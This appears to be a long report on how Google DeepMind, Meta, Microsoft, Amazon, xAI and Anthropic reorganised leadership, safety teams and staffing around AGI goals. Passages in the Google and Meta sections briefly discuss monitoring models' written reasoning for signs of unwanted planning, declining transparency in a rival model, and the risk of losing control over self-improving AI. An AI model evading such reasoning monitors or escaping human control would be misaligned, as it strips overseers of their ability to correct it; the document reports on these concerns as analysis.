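Google showed Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Three engineers at the lab blamed the delays on Google not giving coding enough priority. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in coding and agents. Albergotti estimated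 that its models were about six months behind the best in coding.

The delay explains why Pichai might have wanted a leader more interested in products. Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells the models to businesses, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment for that reason, a source told Cai. Another of Nolan's engineers said that Google usually responds to poor performance with "a huge reorg". But the handover had begun well before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first release date. Kavukcuoglu would also have been an odd person to promote if Pichai had wanted to punish someone for the delay, because he was the lab's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect throughout.

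Staff losses explain the sense of crisis better than they explain Hassabis's new job. Shazeer left less than two years after Google had paid billions to hire him and his team from their start-up. In the same week, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for their AlphaFold system, announced that he was joining Anthropic. Two others who had worked on AlphaFold also went there. Some of Nolan's sources said that colleagues wanted to join OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed their shares, in the hope of becoming very rich. Alphabet had no listing of its own to prepare for, but its rivals' listings were helping to change who worked there. Hassabis did not leave for a rival, though, and any manager worried about morale would have seen that his stepping down could make it worse.

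Three engineers told Nolan that authority was moving from DeepMind's base in London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. This would explain why the lab no longer has a chief executive and why its new head had moved to California the year before. One of the engineers also said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had come out of retirement to help with AI, and staff saw him working more closely with the Gemini teams than Hassabis did.

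Google denied that power was shifting. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. But the person in charge of daily operations now works in Mountain View, so the engineers are right at least about where many decisions will be made. Wanting to control the lab from California does not explain why Google gave Hassabis a role across all of Alphabet, unless perhaps the role was meant to let him step down with dignity.

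Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news, which suggests that investors saw it mainly as a loss. They learned about Hassabis and the four departures at about the same time, so the share price does not show which worried them more. Pichai's memo, which used the word "momentum" in a tenth of its sentences by Gruber's count, does not seem to have reassured them. Investors had other reasons to be nervous, including Alphabet's free cash flow, which spending on chips and data centres had just made negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004.

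Hassabis and Pichai could easily have wanted the same change for different reasons. Hassabis wanted to do something other than manage products, while Pichai needed someone to finish Gemini and catch up in coding. They could both have been honest about AGI as well. The date is harder to explain. Alphabet did not say why it announced everything on one day, but it may have preferred one day of bad headlines to several.

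### Who runs the safety work

Google has divided its safety staff between the lab and the rest of the company. In April 2024 Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other teams had recently moved to Google's central Trust and Safety group, where the company was spending more on testing. Pichai's argument was much the same as the one Mark Chen made at OpenAI two years later, but Google kept some testing outside the lab.

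The lab's research on the dangers of AGI has a separate history. In 2024 the AGI Safety and Alignment team described itself as part of a wider safety organisation led by Anca Dragan. It listed Rohin Shah among its leaders and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, as its executive sponsor. Legg is now the lab's Chief AGI Scientist. Dragan and Shah were still publishing on safety for the lab in September 2026, so they probably still lead the work.

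It is less clear who they report to. Pichai's list of what Kavukcuoglu oversees does not include safety, and Google does not appear to have explained the reporting line since. Dragan most likely reports to Kavukcuoglu, directly or through another manager, because he runs the lab and Hassabis has few direct reports.

If so, Kavukcuoglu has to weigh his safety staff's objections against the release dates he is responsible for. Hassabis faced the same conflict after the Gemini app joined the lab in 2024. But Albergotti named preventing accidental catastrophe as one of Hassabis's passions, and safety researchers worried about a model could once take the problem to a chief executive who shared that concern. They can still ask for his support, but he no longer has the authority to hold back a model himself.

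The lab lost at least one safety researcher over a decision by Google. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's safety team, tried for months to change the company's position and sought Dean's help. He resigned in June. More than 580 employees, including senior researchers at the lab, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Turner objected to how customers would use the models, not to who ran the lab, but the episode suggests that safety staff had limited influence over Google's largest decisions even before August.

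### What Hassabis and the lab have done since

On 16 September Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects. Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The institute's first essays covered economic policy, access to AI around the world, human flourishing, and how far people can follow a model's reasoning, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). Google DeepMind has also advertised for researchers to study life after AGI.

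The directors defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that today's systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon. They were also concerned about the possible loss of control over systems that improve themselves, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute says its essays shouldn't be taken as Google's official view. This gives researchers some freedom to disagree with the company, but it also means Google hasn't committed to anything they recommend.

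Shah and Dragan wrote the essay on reasoning. Many advanced models work through a problem in text before answering, and people can read that text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Shah and Dragan found a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), they thought that competition could discourage companies from correcting the decline and that regulation might help, but that developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent. The warning is useful, but criticising a rival's model is much easier than criticising Gemini, so an essay that found a similar fault in Google's own newest model would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

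Hassabis has since shortened his forecast as well, saying in October that AGI could arrive in two to three years (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that he still worked very closely with Hassabis, but acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on frontier language models (Arabic version in موريس, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). Hassabis therefore did hand over the running of Gemini.

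Google's position in the race has improved a great deal. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a leading lab, and Gemini researchers put the report up at their desks as motivation. According to Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Google has since released four new Gemini models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

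Pichai's reorganisation probably deserves only part of the credit. Kavukcuoglu said the lab had chosen its important investments six or seven months before the interview, which would be April or May, when Hassabis was still chief executive. Kavukcuoglu has no obvious reason to play down what happened after his promotion, although he can also claim credit for the earlier decisions as chief technology officer.

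He attributed the faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors, and said that people would continue to supervise the process, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He also told the Financial Times that Google's constant aim was to reach AGI first. Hassabis's position now looks stranger than it did in August, because he left daily management thinking AGI was near, and the lab he handed over now reports that its models are speeding up their own development. If AGI arrives when Hassabis expects, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai will decide how Google trains and releases it.

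## Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI: divisions named for AGI or superintelligence

In June 2025 Meta put all its work on large AI models into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that November Microsoft formed a superintelligence team. Amazon already had an AGI team, which it grouped with its chip and quantum-computing businesses in December. xAI names its teams after products, although Musk has repeatedly predicted AGI within a year or two. Meta's case is the most informative, because in July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff that the AI progress he had reorganised the company around had been slower than he expected.

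### Why Meta started again

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Fortune (2025) reported that critics accused the company of publishing misleading test results and that it repeatedly delayed the largest version. That month Zuckerberg phoned Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. He advised hiring a few excellent researchers and being willing to start from scratch, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026).

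In June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and made Wang its first chief AI officer. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) explains that the price included money for the business and payments to other shareholders, not just money for Wang. Wang had never run the training of a frontier model, but Zuckerberg chose him largely because he thought Wang could recruit people who had.

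Zuckerberg announced the new division in a memo on 30 June, which Fortune published in full. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta would build "personal superintelligence for everyone". The division took in the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab. It also included a new lab to try to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, would lead it alongside Wang. Zuckerberg named 11 researchers he had recruited, and according to his descriptions, seven had worked on OpenAI's models.

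Altman claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was losing staff to Meta, so he had a reason to make its recruits look greedy. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Still, The New York Times reported in July 2025 that one 24-year-old researcher had negotiated a package of about $250 million over four years.

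The Scale AI deal alone cost about a fifth as much as Meta spent that year on data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets. But Meta also had an obvious business reason to act, because its best model had disappointed people and its rivals were pulling ahead. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, presented the new lab as an attempt to catch up. Meta had also tried to buy Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which would fit a plan to build superintelligence. But it had tried to buy Perplexity too, whose AI search engine would be more useful to a company that wanted better consumer products.

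### Four groups and 600 fewer jobs

Wang reorganised the division within two months. In a memo that ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* quotes from Bloomberg, he told staff that "superintelligence is coming" and that taking it seriously meant organising around research, products and infrastructure. He created four groups:

- TBD Lab, whose initials stand for "to be determined", was a small team under Wang himself that would train Meta's largest models.
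- FAIR would continue long-term research under Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun, who had founded it in 2013.
- Products and Applied Research, under Friedman, would put the models into Meta's consumer products.
- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, would run the infrastructure.

Most of Meta's senior AI leaders now reported to Wang, according to The American Bazaar. The new structure was much like that of any other lab, with research, product and infrastructure staff. Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* mentions superintelligence as the ultimate goal of only one group, TBD Lab. The reorganisation was Meta's fourth of its AI work in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. A company that reorganises that often is probably still looking for a structure that works, so the details of any one version reveal little about its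 plans.

Meta was already considering job cuts in August, according to Chang and Wang's *Meta restructures AI lab into four units, eyes potential job cuts*. On 22 October it cut about 600 jobs from the division but none from TBD Lab, where many of the expensive recruits worked. Alexandr Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025).

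Meta cut jobs at the lab four months after founding it to build superintelligence. Wang had told Zuckerberg in April that the work did not need many people, so the cut followed the original plan. By October 2026 the core group that builds Meta's models had fewer than 200 people and was closer to 100, Exame reported, citing Fortune. A large organisation of engineers, product developers and data-centre staff supports that group. The division as a whole had thousands of staff in its first summer, so the "superintelligence" in its name described the aim of only a small part of it.

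### LeCun's departure

In July 2025 Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, whom he had hired from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new superintelligence group. Zhao reported to Wang (Fortune, 2025). Meta already had a chief scientist, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. LeCun kept his title at FAIR but now had a much younger manager, and Zhao led the research that mattered most to Zuckerberg.

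LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* reports that he quit rather than work under Wang. That may have contributed, but he also had a scientific reason. He had argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and predict what will happen in it. Meta was putting its best-paid researchers and a growing share of its chips into language models, so he would have had a good reason to leave even if he had liked his new manager.

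His departure is therefore better evidence of how Meta hoped to reach superintelligence than of when it expected to. Peebles similarly resigned from OpenAI after the Sora app closed. In both cases, a company concentrated on one line of research and lost a leading supporter of another.

### Applied AI and the layoffs of May 2026

In March 2026 Meta created another AI division, Applied AI, outside Wang's lab. Maher Saba, a vice president from the division that makes Meta's smart glasses, would lead it and report to Bosworth. His teams would build tools, collect data and test models to provide what he called a "data engine" for improving the models that Wang's researchers trained. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reports that each manager might have up to 50 employees.

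Some reports interpreted this as a demotion for Wang. According to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report, he wanted to focus on catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, while Bosworth and Chris Cox, Meta's product chief, wanted to use Facebook and Instagram data to build products people would use. Sources at Meta denied that Zuckerberg was reducing Wang's role. They were probably right, since seven months later the Financial Times described Wang as a possible successor to Zuckerberg, according to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026). But Bosworth did gain control of a large group whose work affects how good Wang's models can be.

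The most unusual part of the plan was the number of employees per manager. A manager who met each of 50 people for half an hour a week would spend 25 hours in those meetings. This can work if employees need little guidance, or if AI tools take over some of the planning and checking. But Meta had been removing managers since 2023, which Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency", so it could have tried this without expecting much from AI.

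On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. It also moved about 7,000 others into AI work and cancelled plans to hire 6,000 more, according to Khaleej Times' *Zuckerberg says he feels 'weight' of layoffs as Meta axes 8,000* (2026). ARY News' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026) reported that the layoffs and transfers together affected about 20% of the workforce. Accounts differ on where the transferred staff went. Daily Tribune's *Zuckerberg pivots Meta deeper amid job cuts* (2026) describes four new organisations, while Tronco's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (2026) puts all 7,000 in Applied AI.

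Meta wanted the savings from its layoffs to help pay for data centres, but they could cover only a small part of the bill. If each of the 8,000 people laid off had cost the company $400,000 a year, an assumed figure, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, about 2% of the $145 billion Meta said it might spend on long-lasting assets in 2026. The savings matter more for Meta's reported profits, because wages count as a cost immediately, while accountants spread the cost of a data centre over years. But a need for money does not explain why Meta moved almost as many people into AI work as it laid off.

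### Zuckerberg's admission

Zuckerberg gave a fuller explanation at an internal meeting on 2 July, according to a recording heard by Reuters. He said executives began planning the restructuring in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and "our top people" worried that Meta would not adapt fast enough. But he said agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and Meta's bets on the new structure had not yet come to fruition. He also admitted executives had misjudged the timing, according to The Straits Times' *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

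Zuckerberg's remarks to staff are some of the best evidence that any lab has reorganised because of what its leaders expected from AI. Thousands of their colleagues had just lost their jobs, and it would have been easier to say only that Meta needed to save money. He described a specific expectation, said when the executives had held it, and admitted that it had been at least premature, whereas companies usually announce such expectations while they still sound impressive.

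However, he was talking about agents taking over more office and programming work within months. This is much narrower than expecting AGI, and an executive could believe it while thinking AGI was decades away. He also did not claim this expectation was the only reason for the layoffs.

Meta's next decisions support his account. In August, Shanklin (2026) reported in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that the AI was not good enough, so the company had dropped a plan that would have meant thousands more layoffs. In September, Meta began asking engineers in Applied AI whether they would like to become managers again. Tronco reported that some of them had been managers before Meta moved them into the division. Meta had cut staff and management when its executives expected rapid progress, and it partly changed course when progress was slower. If its talk of AI had only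 been an excuse to save money, the agents' poor performance would not have been a reason to drop the second plan.

Low morale is another explanation for the return of managers. Bosworth reportedly called the launch of Applied AI "atrocious", according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Development 'Hasn't Accelerated'* (2026). More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against a programme that recorded their clicks and keystrokes. Meta wanted the recordings because an agent can learn to use a computer from examples of people using one. Bosworth first told employees they could not opt out. Meta paused the programme in June after it exposed sensitive data, and Bosworth then promised any future version would be voluntary.

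### What Meta's lab has delivered

Zuckerberg told staff in July that he expected larger benefits from AI within three to six months. Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out personal tasks, on 8 September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. The lab's first models under Wang had trailed those of competitors. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it considers the lab's first frontier-class model. The release came a little over 15 months after Zuckerberg's founding memo, so the lab roughly kept to his schedule if Meta's description is right.

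The lab has also kept recruiting. In August it hired Luke Metz, a prominent researcher who had returned to OpenAI earlier in the year, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

Meta's spending, and the financial risk it carries, is the strongest sign that the division is more than a name. The company put $72.2 billion into data centres and other long-lasting assets in 2025, and in January 2026 it expected to spend at least $115 billion that year. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this minimum rose with every quarterly report and reached $135 billion by October. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had taken him aside several times in late 2025 to say that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

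Meta could be spending this much because it expects superintelligence or because it expects better advertising. Better AI can help it choose which posts and advertisements to show people, and the data centres can run that software even if the lab never produces superintelligence. In August, analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly wanted products that would keep people using Meta's apps and so sell more advertising.

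On 22 November 2026 Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He also warned that people might not keep control of AI systems that improve themselves without limits. After an angry public reaction, he said he did not think this outcome was inevitable, and cited Zuckerberg's view that most computing power should serve customers rather than AI that improves itself. That view fits the "personal" superintelligence of the 2025 memo better than it fits the ordinary meaning of the word, since many people who expect superintelligence think AI will reach it by improving itself.

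### Microsoft's superintelligence team

Microsoft announced its team on 6 November 2025, nine days after a revised contract with OpenAI gave it the right to pursue AGI independently. It chose Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had run Microsoft's consumer AI business since 2024, to lead the team. The contract is the best explanation for the timing, but it does not explain why Microsoft wanted that right.

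Suleyman said the team would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that serve people, remain under their control and have limits on what they can do. He was especially interested in systems far better than people in a particular field, such as medical diagnosis. This is a more modest goal than superintelligence as most researchers use the word. A program that diagnoses disease better than any doctor but can't write a contract would count as a success for his team without even being an AGI.

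Microsoft already had a promising result in medicine. In June 2025 its researchers tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system began with a short description of a patient, chose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and then made a diagnosis. It was right in about 85% of cases, compared with 20% for a group of experienced doctors. The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who could not consult colleagues or reference books as they normally would. The best version of the system ran on OpenAI's o3 model, so Microsoft still depended on another company for the underlying model.

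That dependence gave Microsoft a strong commercial reason to form the team. Microsoft was selling products built on the models of a company that was also becoming a competitor. Even a software company with no opinion about AGI might want its own models in that position, to cut costs and bargain from greater strength. Microsoft could have called the group a foundation-model team, but Meta had used "superintelligence" for its own division five months earlier, so imitation may explain part of the name.

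In March 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, under shared leadership. Jacob Andreou took charge of the product and reported to Nadella. Four months after announcing the superintelligence team, Suleyman gave up daily responsibility for consumer Copilot to concentrate on models and superintelligence.

Suleyman's new job may have been a demotion, because consumer Copilot had far fewer users than ChatGPT and he lost control of Microsoft's best-known AI product. But it also gave him more time to lead the superintelligence team's research. Google DeepMind made almost the opposite change that August, when Hassabis gave up control of the models to focus on broad questions about AGI. Suleyman had more influence over what Microsoft builds than Hassabis had at Google after these changes, because Suleyman still controlled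 the models.

The models that Microsoft released in April 2026 transcribed speech, generated voices and created images. They were useful for its products and cloud customers, but many companies sell similar specialised tools. Microsoft does not publish a separate budget or headcount for the team, so outsiders can't tell how much of its AI spending supports Suleyman's aim and how much supports models like these.

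### Amazon puts AGI together with chips

Amazon first named a team AGI in 2023, when Rohit Prasad, formerly chief scientist for its voice assistant Alexa, took charge of its largest models. On 17 December 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that Prasad was leaving. The AGI team would join the groups that design Amazon's chips and study quantum computing, all under Peter DeSantis, a 27-year veteran of the company who had run much of its cloud infrastructure. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, would lead research on frontier models.

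Jassy's reason was that Amazon could improve its models, chips and cloud software by developing them together. Chip designers have to decide years in advance which calculations a chip should do fastest. If they work with the people who train the models, they can learn early that, for example, a future model will store its numbers in a more compact form, and build circuits for that form. The researchers can also design models that suit the chips Amazon already has. This can reduce the cost of training and running models.

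The argument is sensible, but it doesn't depend on AGI being possible. Google has designed chips for its own AI since the mid-2010s because they save money. The quantum-computing team is even harder to connect with AGI, since quantum computers play no practical part in training today's language models. Jassy seems to have grouped several promising technologies under an executive he trusted, and Prasad's departure meant one of them needed a new head anyway.

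In DeSantis, he chose an expert in computing infrastructure to lead Amazon's AI researchers, whereas Meta had looked for someone who could recruit leading researchers. The choice suits Amazon's business of renting out computers, including to other labs. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to use large amounts of computing power from Trainium, the AI chip that DeSantis's organisation designs. Amazon can therefore profit from its chips even if another company builds the first AGI.

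Amazon's own models, called Nova, have been less prominent than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Amazon launched the second generation two weeks before Jassy's announcement, so those models were not a result of the new structure. David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco, left within a few months of the reorganisation. He had worked on agents that use a web browser, which is closer to a practical product than to the broad ability that the lab's name suggests.

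### xAI joins SpaceX and loses its founders

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to press reports at the time. Musk controlled both companies, so he did not have to persuade an independent buyer that xAI was worth that much.

Musk argued that AI would need more electricity than people could easily supply on Earth, and that SpaceX could launch data centres into orbit, where they would run on sunlight. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to generate computing power for AI within two or three years. Engineers would first have to find affordable ways to launch the equipment, cool it in a vacuum and repair or replace it. If Musk believed his prediction, the merger was a serious preparation for much larger AI systems. But the merger also gave xAI, which was spending far more than it earned, a parent with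 a profitable rocket and satellite business. When SpaceX listed its shares four months later, Musk could offer investors an AI company and a space company together.

Within days, Musk reorganised xAI into four main teams, for the chatbot Grok (including its voice version), coding, images and video, and Macrohard. The Macrohard team, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, was to build AI agents that could do everything a software company does. Although the team's name does not mention AGI, its task is closer to AGI than anything in Amazon's announcement, because a software company employs people to plan, write, test, sell and manage.

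Musk said xAI had outgrown its old structure, and that reorganising had meant parting with some people. Co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left that week. Toby Pohlen, another co-founder, left within weeks of taking charge of Macrohard. Musk had started the company in 2023 with 11 others. Four had left before the merger, and the other seven had left by the end of March, according to press reports.

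These departures are hard to fit into a careful plan for AGI. Some founders left for their own reasons, such as illness or a new company, but a leader who expected AGI within a year would normally try hard to keep the people who best understood his models. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. That plausibly explains the reorganisation without AGI, and it is more believable because it reflects badly on his own management.

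### Comparing the names with the work

| Company | Unit and date | Its head reports to | Staff or money | Models or products | First major change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Superintelligence Labs, June 2025 | Zuckerberg | 100 to 200 in the core model team; company capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026 | Muse and Muse Wonder | Split into four groups after two months |
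| Microsoft | Superintelligence team, November 2025 | Nadella | No separate figures | Speech, voice and image models | Suleyman gave up consumer Copilot after four months |
| Amazon | AGI, chips and quantum computing, December 2025 | Jassy | No separate figures | Nova 2, launched before the change | Head of the San Francisco AGI lab left within months |
| xAI | Four product teams, February 2026 | Musk | Part of SpaceX | Grok | Head of Macrohard left within weeks |

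A unit's name was a poor guide to its work. Amazon's AGI team belongs to an organisation whose clearest advantage is in chips, and xAI gave its most ambitious project a joke name. Reporting lines do not distinguish the companies either. At all four, the unit's head reported directly to the chief executive, which shows only that the chief executives thought AI was important.

Spending and tolerance for disruption are more useful for comparing these companies. Meta spent the most on a fresh start, since it already had a large AI research organisation and was willing to replace its leaders, much of its staff and its family of models. Microsoft and Amazon hedged by funding their own models while holding stakes in competing labs. These investments are compatible with expecting AGI soon, because a company that expects AGI but doesn't know who will build it has a very good reason to own part of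 a rival. They do suggest less confidence in the teams named for it, since a company sure of building AGI first would have little reason to hold such a stake.

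## Anthropic: hiring and staffing as AI agents take on the work

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce. The researchers found that junior people made up a much smaller share of the company's technical staff, and of its new technical hires, than in early 2025. But Anthropic was growing so fast that it probably employed more junior technical staff than before. Over roughly the same period, AI agents came to work several times as many hours as the employees directing them. The study is unusually detailed for a lab writing about itself, but all its figures come from a company that sells the AI and was about to sell its shares.

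### What the researchers measured

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job applicants, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. They also interviewed 17 of the company's more than 3,500 employees. The interviews help to explain the numbers, but they are too few to represent the whole company. Nathan Wilmers is a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Regina Catipon is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian. The other two authors, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, are economists at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

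"Junior" in the study refers to an employee's job level, not age. Employees direct interactive agents, while autonomous agents work without such direction. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026 the two together worked more hours than Anthropic's people for the first time. By August the interactive agents alone worked six times as many hours as employees. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

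An hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. An engineer can leave six agents running all afternoon, and some may fail or repeat each other's work. Counting the time agents spend waiting for instructions would also make the ratio much less meaningful, but that time is probably excluded, since Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* describes the hours as active.

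| Measure | Start | End | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% | Early 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% | Early 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Technical share of all staff | 61% | 56% | About a year |
| Agent coding sessions per non-technical employee, per month | 2 | 90 | August 2025 to May 2026 |
| Code commits per engineer, with the start set at 1 | 1 | 5.1 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
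| Share of interactive sessions spent managing agents | 10% | 22% | Autumn 2025 to spring 2026 |

### A falling share of a growing company

A company can employ more junior people even as their share of the staff falls. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 61% of them technical, and 21% of the technical staff are junior, or about 128 people. If the company triples in size while the technical share falls to 56% and the junior share of technical staff falls to 14%, it will have about 235 junior technical employees. That is over 80% more than before, but they will make up less than 8% of all employees, down from nearly 13%.

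This is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's real numbers, because the published figures cover different periods. NDTV reported that the company had tripled in a year. But Observer put its headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put it at more than 3,500 in October 2026. Headcount grew by only about half between those dates, so much of the tripling must have happened before 2026.

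Nobody in the example lost a job, but some junior applicants may have missed the chance to start a career at the imaginary company. If both shares had stayed the same, it would have had about 384 junior technical staff after tripling, or 149 more than it does. About 128 of those missing jobs come from the lower junior share, and about 21 from the shift towards non-technical staff.

It is unclear whether Anthropic now hires fewer juniors each month. Juniors' share of technical hires fell to a third of its earlier level, so the number of junior hires also fell unless technical hiring at least tripled. NDTV reported that technical hiring grew, but it may not have grown that much.

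Some coverage confused hiring relative to revenue with total hiring. A TechRadar article, *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, claimed that hiring as a whole had seemingly dropped, citing the researchers' finding that Anthropic "has hired less per dollar of revenue" than earlier large technology companies. But a company can hire less per dollar of revenue while hiring more people than ever, provided that its revenue grows faster than its staff.

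The technical share fell because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster than engineering and research. The researchers attributed part of this to AI, which lets people outside engineering write their own software. One sales representative built a dashboard and a system for tracking potential customers in three to four hours. But Anthropic was also winning business customers and preparing to list its shares, so it would have needed more salespeople and accountants even without coding agents.

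Administrative staff are a better example of AI limiting growth outside the technical departments, because a company that triples in size would normally need many more of them. Anthropic kept their number low. Agents took over much of the scheduling, email and purchase-request checks, although the company also gave some work to outside contractors, according to 华尔街见闻.

### Did AI cause the fall in junior hiring?

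Advertisements for junior technical jobs fell particularly sharply after December 2025. In January 2026, people in the core technical teams began discussing whether they needed fewer junior colleagues, since Claude was increasingly able to write code and find bugs. By April, engineering and research teams were giving junior jobs lower priority. When Anthropic surveyed its managers that month, around a third in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

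The survey is good evidence that AI affected some hiring decisions, because these managers decide whom to recruit. However, about two-thirds of the machine-learning managers and four-fifths of the software managers did not report hiring less because of AI. The question also seems to have covered hiring in general, so the answers do not show how many managers had cut back on junior hires in particular.

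Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that AI could plausibly replace junior engineers first because they usually carry out well-defined tasks that somebody else has chosen. A manager might ask a new engineer to fix a particular bug and add a test for it, but ask a senior one to work out why a whole service keeps failing. Claude needs much less supervision on the first task than on the second. Claude's effect on hiring was especially abrupt for performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said that Claude's usefulness to them "basically overnight changed what we were looking for".

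The researchers also found that junior staff numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work, 华尔街见闻 reported. Comparing jobs within Anthropic helps rule out causes that affected the whole company, such as its coming listing. The comparison is not conclusive, because those jobs may have needed more experienced people anyway.

Junior hiring had been falling across the industry well before Anthropic's figures begin. Shibu's *AI Is Taking Over Entry-Level Tech Jobs* reported data from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks job changes on LinkedIn. New graduates made up 7% of hires in 2024 at big technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. That was a quarter lower than in 2023 and less than half the level before the pandemic. At start-ups the share fell from 30% in 2019 to under 6% in 2024. SignalFire's head of research thought AI was a significant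 reason, but the coding agents that Anthropic's managers describe were not yet widely used. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of the earlier fall.

The SignalFire data is also the closest thing to a comparison with Google, but it is two years old and counts only new graduates, not all junior staff. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published similar figures for its AI staff, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's experience is typical of the leading labs.

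Anthropic may also have found experienced people unusually easy to hire, since its upcoming stock market listing reportedly attracted staff from Google DeepMind. A manager who can choose between a new graduate and an experienced Google researcher may prefer the researcher for reasons unrelated to AI. AI probably explains a substantial part of the fall in the junior share since December 2025, but the study can't separate its effect from that of having so many experienced applicants.

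### More output, but how much more value?

If agents do the work of junior staff, output per person should rise, and the researchers found large increases. The biggest was in code, where commits (sets of changes saved to a shared codebase) per engineer rose about fivefold in six months. Commits by managers, who mostly supervise other people's programming, doubled.

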